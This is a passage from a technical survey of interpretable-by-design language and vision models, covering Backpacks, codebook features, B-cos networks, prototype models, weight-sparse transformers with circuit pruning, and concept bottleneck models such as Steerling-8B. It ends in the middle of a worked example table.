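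Each sense therefore has a fixed list of scores, and context only scales the list up or down. Suppose one sense of "science" gives "fiction" a score of 10 and "denial" a score of 6. With a weight of 0.3, it adds 3 and 1.8 to their totals, and with a weight of 0.1, it adds 1 and 0.6. It can never add more to "denial" than to "fiction". In the trained model, one sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another promotes "settled", and a third promotes "experiments" and "clones".

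Editing a sense has a similar effect wherever the word appears. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many professions carried gender stereotypes. They measured bias by giving the model prompts that each mentioned one profession, then dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller. Deleting sense 10 reduced the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing how much of it to delete for each profession reduced the ratio to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer reduced its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The remaining bias must come from the other senses, the other words or the weights.

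The Backpack's sense weights are opaque because a complete transformer computes them, using 124 million of the model's 170 million parameters. A reader can see that sense 10 of "nurse" raised the probability of "she", but not why the transformer gave that sense so much weight. The readable part can also be unwieldy, since a prediction at the end of a 512-token passage is the sum of 8,192 weighted senses.

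The Backpack needed 46 million extra parameters, for its sense vectors, to match the perplexity of an ordinary transformer the size of its weighting network (20.1 against 20.2). It was better at predicting the last word of long passages but worse on a grammar test, scoring 76.3% against 81.9%. Hewitt and colleagues did not train anything larger.

### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) tries to make a network's hidden states readable. It gives parts of a transformer a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The network then replaces its activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codes most similar to it by cosine similarity.

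Suppose $k=1$ and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). An activation of (3, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89 with these codes, so later layers receive (1, 0). They would receive the same vector for (0.3, 0.1). Because a code is either on or off, the network can't pass information through small activations that LayerNorm scales back up, as it could with SoLU.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tune a trained model with its usual loss, and the gradient reaches only the codes that the network picked. The network picks codes by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so the codes could grow until training became unstable. A second loss prevents this by keeping the codes close to the vectors they replace. The discreteness comes entirely from the structure, so this is a constraint method by the removal test.

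In one experiment, a small transformer learned to predict the output of a machine with 100 states. Each of its MLP layers had only 128 neurons, far fewer than the combinations of state and digit that the model tracked. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped in the codes for a different state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to match that state. These results came from the strictest model, which allowed one active code per codebook. Only 64% of its transitions were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. Allowing 128 active codes raised the share of valid transitions to 96% but made the state much harder to read.

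In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, codebooks with eight active codes lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Codes detected simple patterns, such as years, with precision over 30 points higher than the best neurons, though Tamkin and colleagues had picked codes that already looked simple. Codes also affect what the model writes. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%.

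The codebooks in this model covered only the attention heads, and the MLP layers wrote to the residual stream as usual. The codes also don't explain how one layer's codes lead to the next layer's. Their labels can be confusing too. A code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because the network stores information in neighbouring tokens. Gao and colleagues note that codebooks remain untested in larger models.

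### B-cos networks

Many explanations of a single prediction give each pixel or word a score. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) designed image classifiers for which such scores add up exactly to the output. They replace the dot product in each neuron with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the input has length 10. A neuron whose weights point the same way as the input outputs 10 for any $B$. At an angle of 60 degrees, the output is 5 for $B=1$, which is an ordinary dot product, and 2.5 for $B=2$. The output reaches its maximum only if weights and input are aligned. A loss that rewards high scores for the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

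For any particular input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. There are no biases, and the matrices multiply together into one:

$$f(x)=W_L(x)\cdots W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

A pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in $W(x)$. Because $W(x)$ itself depends on the input, the contributions can be misleading even though they sum exactly to the output. For example, if a neuron with $B=2$ and $\hat w=(1,0)$ receives the input (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8. The first feature's contribution is 1.8 and the second's is zero, yet lowering the second feature from 4 to 0 would raise the output to 3.

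Böhle and colleagues converted four standard classifiers into B-cos networks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose by 0.6 percentage points for one and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the others. Training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. To test the explanations, they arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the explanation for each class assigned its score to the image of that class. The B-cos explanations came close to the best possible result and beat every post-hoc method they tried.

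Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the design to text classifiers in *B-cos LM*. Accuracy dropped by about a point or less on two data sets and by 4.2 points on film reviews. Masking the words ranked highest by the B-cos explanation lowered the predicted class's probability by 14.6 points more, on average, than masking those ranked highest by the best post-hoc explanation of an ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from the change of model. When both methods explained the same B-cos model, the B-cos explanation led the best post-hoc method by between 5 and 15 points. Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand, in a sample of 50 texts.

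A higher $B$ concentrates the explanation on fewer words, but it can make the model rely on the wrong ones. Among texts containing the word "black", 49% were labeled hate speech. The ordinary model flagged 53% of them, and B-cos models flagged 57% at $B=1.5$ and 74% at $B=2.5$.

### Prototype language models

A prototype network explains a prediction by pointing to typical cases, as a birdwatcher might say that this bird looks like that one. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), at Harvard University and the company Guide Labs, apply the idea to text in *Prototype Language Models*. Their architecture, PRISM, keeps an ordinary transformer and adds a bank of learned vectors, the prototypes, at the end. It compares the final hidden state $z$ with every prototype by cosine similarity and keeps the highest positive values, $a_i$. The scores for the next token are then

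$$Wz=Wr+\sum_i a_i\,Wp_i,\qquad r=z-\sum_i a_i\,p_i$$

where $W$ turns a hidden state into token scores and $r$ is a residual. Like a Backpack sense, each prototype $p_i$ promotes a fixed list of tokens. In a children's story about something broken that "can be fixed with a little", one prototype supports "bit", another supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love" and "care".

One added loss pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of text, and another pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. The prototypes are not copies of training examples, but researchers can then look up the training passages that activate each one most. In a small model, these losses raised the similarity between prototypes and their closest real hidden states from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. In a sentence about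 a birthday cake, the main prototype promoted "tiger" and "gorilla" without these losses, and "cake" and "pastry" with them.

The residual is whatever the prototypes leave out, so the two terms always add up to $Wz$, the score an ordinary model would compute from the same hidden state. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would only make the residual larger, without changing any prediction. A sparse autoencoder has the same property if its error is added back. PRISM therefore works more like a penalty than a constraint, with losses that train the transformer to produce hidden states that a few prototypes can rebuild. This mostly worked in the small model. Deleting the prototype term raised the loss by 8.1, while deleting the residual raised it by 0.64, though 0.64 is still half of the original loss.

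Ley and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The table compares them with ordinary models after 10 billion tokens of training. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Size and training text | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: PRISM | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
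| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6B, Nemotron | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The largest FineWeb-Edu run came later than the others and used different settings, with 32 active prototypes instead of 256, so its better result may not be due to size alone. At 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes add 1.7% to the parameter count and slow training by less than 3%. But on the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens of training to overtake the results the ordinary model reached with 10 billion.

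In return, developers can quickly trace an output to training data. On a 124-million-parameter model, PRISM ranked training examples by their influence 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established method. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but Ley and colleagues did not retrain the model without the top examples to see whether its output changed. They also suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes in a larger model to reduce sexual content. The average score for such content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with no measurable loss of quality.

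PRISM explains only the last step of the computation. It shows which prototypes supported a word, but the dozens of transformer layers that activated those prototypes are as opaque as before. As future work, Ley and colleagues propose putting prototypes inside these layers.

### Exact but hard to understand

For a given input, every neuron in an ordinary ReLU network is either on or off, so a ReLU network without biases also reduces exactly to one matrix times the input. Böhle and colleagues point out that these matrices are accurate summaries, but people generally can't make sense of them. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos design to networks that process graphs, explains why B-cos matrices are easier to interpret by pointing to alignment, which ReLU weights generally lack.

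Eigenvectors can also be exact but misleading when features overlap. Suppose a bilinear layer detects two features with directions $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, and outputs $(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2$. The eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, but $a$ and $b$ are not, so the decomposition returns their sum and difference, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. These eigenvectors reproduce the output exactly, but each one mixes the two features. Superposition makes overlaps like this common, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic.

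Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and add that "we believe no architecture is." Experiments by Pearce and colleagues support this view. When they trained a digit classifier on clean images, its top eigenvectors picked out stray pixels, many near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images produced eigenvectors that looked like pen strokes and digits. The architecture was the same and the decomposition was exact in both cases, so the readable patterns came from the change in training.

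## Training with almost all weights held at zero

Weight-sparse transformers have the same kinds of layers as ordinary language models, but almost all of their weights are zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained them (this is not the Gao who led the survey of intrinsic interpretability). *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the project as a bet that a network will be easier to understand if it has many more neurons but only a few dozen connections per neuron.

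Superposition gives one reason to expect this. In the triangle example, feature B's direction uses both coordinates, so a neuron needs two weights to read it, but would need only one if B had its own coordinate. Under a tight limit on nonzero weights, a model that spreads its features over many coordinates has fewer weights left for everything else. The limit doesn't restrict width, so researchers can add neurons and residual channels (the coordinates of the residual stream) without increasing the number of nonzero weights.

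### Cutting weights after every step

Gao and colleagues train with AdamW, a standard optimizer. After each step, they keep only the weights largest in magnitude in every matrix and set the rest to zero, so that each matrix has the same share of nonzero weights. Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which two may be nonzero, and they are currently 0.90, 0.02, 0 and 0. The next AdamW step changes them to 0.89, 0.01, 0.03 and −0.01. Only 0.89 and 0.03 are kept, so the third connection replaces the second. Weights at zero can return this way because they still receive gradients. But a zero weight has to become larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept in a single step, or it is set back to zero.

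The model starts dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The limit covers biases and token embeddings too. Neurons and attention channels that would be left with fewer than four nonzero weights are likely to die, so Gao and colleagues make an exception for them, but many neurons still die.

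Holding almost all weights at zero is a constraint rather than a penalty, because the loss has no term for sparsity. The number of nonzero weights is limited, so a useful weight can be kept only if another is set to zero, however much it would reduce the loss. Unlike an L1 penalty, this method doesn't shrink the weights it keeps.

Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty on a differentiable estimate of the number of nonzero weights. In a toy language task, it gave a slightly higher loss than the cut at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all the model's weights, after which it stopped learning. To prevent this, they removed the reward for sparsity beyond a fixed level, which made the penalty work more like a limit.

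### What the limit on activations adds

The cut determines which connections exist but does not limit how many neurons are active at once, so Gao and colleagues add a TopK rule that keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. The rule applies to MLP neurons, to attention channels, and to what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. This limit is much milder than the one in the Sparse Transformer. A moderate limit improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but a stricter one made it worse. Sparser weights also made activity in the residual stream more concentrated, although no rule limited the stream itself.

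Two further changes make the sparse parts easier to read. The models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries but doesn't subtract the mean. It turns (2, 0, 2, 0) into (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0), so zeros stay zero, whereas LayerNorm would turn them into −1. The models also have a dense table that scores every possible next token given only the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens usually follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds about four million numbers, but each is easy to interpret because it scores a single pair of tokens.

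### Finding the smallest circuit

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations. One task requires closing a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. Another requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A node is an MLP neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. To find a circuit, they freeze the model and train a mask that keeps or deletes each node, using the same mask for every prompt and token. The training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, so they use a penalty to find circuits in a model trained under a constraint. Because the choice to keep or delete a node has no useful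 gradient, they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve.

Deleting a node means fixing its activation at its average over the training text (mean ablation). The node then carries no information about the current prompt, but later layers still receive a typical value from it. After training the mask, the researchers adjust the number of nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two options would give a loss of 0.69. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores to improve its calibration, but say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

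### Sixteen times smaller, at a price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The difference was about the same at every target loss. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of the difference may arise because the measure counts edges. A dense circuit in which ten neurons each read ten channels has 100 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same neurons and channels might have 15. Sparse training would then reduce the edge count even if it didn't reduce the number of neurons and channels a person has to understand.

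Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting text. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrank the circuits and improved prediction. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

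Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the models harder to interpret, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units designed for solid blocks of numbers, so they process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Training also requires gradients for all the weights that are at zero. Gao and colleagues expect some inefficiency to remain even on specialized hardware, because routing individual weights to where they are needed takes extra space on a chip.

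They therefore don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In a post about the work, Gao says the long-term aim is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems work.

The drawbacks of sparse training would be harder to justify if dense networks were already easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that architectural problems and weak tools made the neurons of an early image model look more tangled than they were. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. That would remove one reason for sparse training, but researchers would still have to trace thousands of connections per neuron in a dense network.

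### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It uses two MLP neurons and one attention head. In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

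In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotes of either type. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Several layers later, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends most to the token with the largest key.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the query is 1, the opening quote has a key of 5, and nine other tokens have keys and values of 0. The opening quote then gets 94% of the attention. If it is a double quote, its value is 1 and the head outputs 0.94, which raises the score for a closing double quote. If it is a single quote, its value is −1 and the head outputs −0.94, so a closing single quote scores higher.

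Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on the full range of training text. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero. The node that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere, though they chose this node as an especially clear example. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 may matter in text where no string needs closing.

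Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to understand. In the circuit for variable types, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first assigns it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there. The channels involved have 100 edges, and the team doubts it could have found the circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

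### An error predicted from a circuit

In another task, the model must predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The sparse model detects opening brackets, and an attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far. If the average exceeds a threshold applied by a later head, the model predicts two closing brackets.

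An average is an unreliable way to count brackets, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, and so does one among 10. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and a flat list as nested when an earlier comment contains unmatched brackets. Gao and colleagues tested both cases and found both errors. Long lists also caused errors in the model before pruning and in dense models of similar ability.

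This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the circuit led to a correct prediction about how the complete model would behave on new inputs. It is weaker evidence that the dense models also take an average, since other ways of counting brackets could fail on long lists too. Gao and colleagues' description of the circuit covers six channels with 283 edges, and omits another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. In a few places they also removed a component that seemed redundant and rescaled another to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition if done carelessly.

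### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit that solves a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges.

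Drori then tested whether pruning could produce circuits the model doesn't use. One task was to continue sentences like "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the pruned model had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The full model was not trained to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so pruning does find real behaviour more easily. But since it can also find nonsense behaviour with 30 nodes, finding a circuit of that size is weak evidence that the model uses it.

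Even for the real task, the pruned circuit could work differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head focused on the name. Pruning had removed the nodes that direct attention, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names.

Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned and full models. In the circuit for another task, one node was negative for female names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. A node in the question-mark circuit separated questions from statements, but it didn't do so in the full model. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

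The most direct test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. With two male names, the first method still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

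On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced circuits that used only the second method and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences. A researcher who ran the pruning once could easily have got one of these circuits and drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

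Drori attributes these failures to the pruning, not to sparse training. The failures also don't directly apply to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small and looked for circuits for four tasks. Even though they used averages, deleting the circuit barely reduced performance, or even improved it, on two of the tasks. But about a third of the model's weights were nonzero, it had no limit on activations, and they selected nodes by estimated effect instead of learning a mask. The result is therefore weak evidence about much sparser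 models.

### Repairing the pruning

Part of the problem comes from normalization. Deleting nodes makes the final activations smaller, and the normalization before the output scales them back up. Suppose 100 nodes each push slightly towards the right answer. A circuit that keeps five of them pushes much less, but normalization can make up most of the difference. Drori prevented this by recording the scaling factors in the full model and using them in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this doesn't solve the whole problem.

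Another repair deals with nodes that cancel each other out. Suppose two nodes add 5 and −5 to the score for the right answer. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but deleting only the second raises the score by 5. A search over thousands of nodes can exploit such combinations to produce almost any required output. Researchers who decompose models' parameters have met the same problem. They delete random subsets of the discarded nodes, or subsets chosen adversarially to do the most damage. If the discarded nodes are irrelevant, the output should hardly change whichever subset is deleted.

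Causal scrubbing is even stricter. It replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on other inputs, not with an average. It also requires nodes' values to be interchangeable whenever the explanation gives them the same meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test. Drori, who thinks the test may be too strict but points in the right direction, proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

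### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to interpret single weights instead. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested short rules for single weights that apply to the whole training text, not just to one task. The share of weights that pass depends on how strict the test is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports in its abstract that 17 to 35% of nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, compared with 5 to 9% in dense models. These figures match the results of a single check on new text. Requiring the rules to hold reliably over ten more samples cut the rates to at most 15% for sparse models and 1.5% for dense ones.

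The stricter test therefore widened the relative gap, partly because the scores for dense models were less stable. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights. In Pythia-70m, a dense model, the figure was 47%, and the rest depended on which text the researchers sampled. Single weights in dense models also tend to have small effects, which are harder to measure. But sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test.

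The rules can add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in a model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in one of Drori's models responds to verbs of speech. Some inputs raise its activation for words like "whispered", and others lower it for "thought" and "believed". The researchers examined the 20 strongest of its 86 inputs, because the others had effects too small to measure.

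Some weights need rules that cover more than one token. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. No rule about the current token could describe where this weight mattered, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The best single-token rule scored −0.98, where 1 is near-perfect and 0.75 is the pass mark. When the rule could also use the preceding eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Many weights may fail because the rules can't express what those weights respond to, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

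*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* suggests why a dense model's connections are hard to read even after researchers have found readable features. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer with more interpretable units and calculated the direct connections between tokens, units and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so the largest ones were not a reliable guide to what the model does. The researchers attribute this interference to the narrow residual stream that all the connections share. A model that gives each concept its own channel should have less of it.

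### Bridges to existing models

Sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Every bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

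One added loss penalizes errors in these translations. Two others measure how well each model's layers can continue the other's computation. For the first of these, the dense model processes a prompt up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The loss is high if the output differs from the dense model's own prediction. The second makes the same comparison but starts with the sparse model and switches to the dense one. Each run switches only once because testing every mixture of sparse and dense layers would take too many runs.

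Bridges turn a constraint method into a hybrid by adding losses to the sparsity constraint. The method needs both, because sparse weights make the second model easier to read than the first, while the added losses push it to compute its answers in the same way as the first.

Gao and colleagues coupled a sparse four-layer model to a dense one and found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, calculated how the channel would change for a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second channel represented whether a line of code should end in a colon, and changing it had a weaker effect.

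These experiments show that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take less computation than explaining everything a model does.

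Direct comparisons cannot easily establish whether sparse and dense models use the same circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple proofs. They compared circuits from dense models with circuits from models in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many attention heads, but much of that overlap disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random.

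Yan and colleagues use less compute by making a dense model's weights sparse after training. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers can delete it as they would a neuron. When they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the model reached a loss of 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, reached 3.45.

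The conversion used 21 million tokens of text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The first figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2, but that training doesn't need to be repeated when the model already exists. The loss was 3.90 before the adjustment, so the converted model owes much of its performance to further training. Its circuits may therefore differ from those of the original GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also warn against treating every unit as independent or monosemantic.

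## Hybrids with labelled concepts

A researcher who finds a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer still has to work out what each neuron represents. Concept bottleneck models avoid that step by assigning meanings to units before training. Researchers choose a list of concepts, label examples with them, and train the network to compute its output from units that predict these labels.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

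Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarize it as two steps:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

The first network, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$. The second, $\psi$, predicts the answer $y$ from the scores alone. A concept loss compares the scores with human labels, and a prediction loss compares the answer with the correct one. In the original version, $\psi$ is linear, so the answer is a weighted sum of scores for concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak". If the model misidentifies a bird because it missed the red wings, a user can correct that score and see what the model would have answered.

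But a unit's score may encode information beyond the concept the unit is named after. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. Suppose two species both have red wings, and no concept on the list separates them. The network could give the first species a "red wings" score of 0.99 and the second 0.90. Both scores are close to the correct label of 1, so the concept loss is small, at 0.01 and 0.11. Yet $\psi$ can separate the species by whether the score is above 0.95. A user would read both scores as "yes" and miss the difference.

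Leakage doesn't make an explanation wrong about cause and effect. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Changing the unit changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, but the label describes only part of what changed.

Koh and colleagues dealt with this by training $\psi$ on the true labels instead of the predicted scores. The labels are all 0 or 1, so $\psi$ never learns to use differences between scores such as 0.99 and 0.90. This training also excludes the mistakes that $\phi$ will make when no labels are available.

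### Side channels

Preventing leakage doesn't supply information missing from the concept list. If nobody labelled the property that separates two species, a strict bottleneck can't tell them apart. According to Gao and colleagues' survey, Mahinpei and colleagues, and later Havasi and colleagues, therefore added a side channel $z$, so that $y=f(c,z)$ and $z$ can hold whatever the concepts leave out. Concept embedding models instead keep more information by giving each concept a vector rather than a single number, which presumably also leaves more room for leakage.

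With a side channel, the network no longer needs to overload its concept scores, but it can now predict without using them. If $z$ also encodes wing colour, correcting the "red wings" score may barely change the prediction. CB-LLM, a language model that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, uses adversarial training to keep concept information out of the side channel. A second network is trained to detect the concepts from the side channel, while the model is trained to make it fail. As with training against a probe, the information could survive in a form that the second network misses.

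CB-LLM's concepts were also few and specific to each task. For a collection of news articles, the concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. A general language model needs many more concepts.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, the company that worked on PRISM, is the largest attempt to build such a model. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text one 64-token block at a time and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts often span several tokens. The masks also give the model a trained representation of missing information, which the researchers use as a baseline to measure how much each word of a prompt influenced the output.

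They found no concept list broad enough for general text, so they used language models to build one. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and had a model describe each chunk with short tags, which produced 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up in the same cluster. Then they discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone.

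A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Sparse concept anchoring, by contrast, needed labels for fewer than a hundred examples. The labels often fit their chunks only loosely. On held-out chunks, a language model rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means the connection is minimal.

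Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people could recognize the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label, compared with all text. Nine people saw only these lists and wrote their own names for them. They considered the words a recognizable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or 2.08. The library's names are therefore mostly sensible, at least where the word lists are coherent. But the study did not test Steerling-8B itself, because the words came from the training text, not the model's activations.

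### An exact sum that forces nothing

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the matrix that turns a hidden state into token scores. It splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

Each known concept $i$ has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The unknown concepts work the same way, but they have no labels, so training determines what they represent. There are 101,196 unknown concepts, three times the number of known ones. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is the residual.

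The output matrix is linear, so the score of any token $y$ splits exactly as well:

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the matrix's row for that token. The first term splits further into one contribution per known concept. A user can therefore read off, for instance, how much a concept for gardening raised the score of "soil".

However, as in PRISM, the residual is simply whatever the concepts miss, $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$, so the three parts add up to $h$ no matter what the concepts are. Suppose that $h=(3,1)$:

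| Concepts | Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) |
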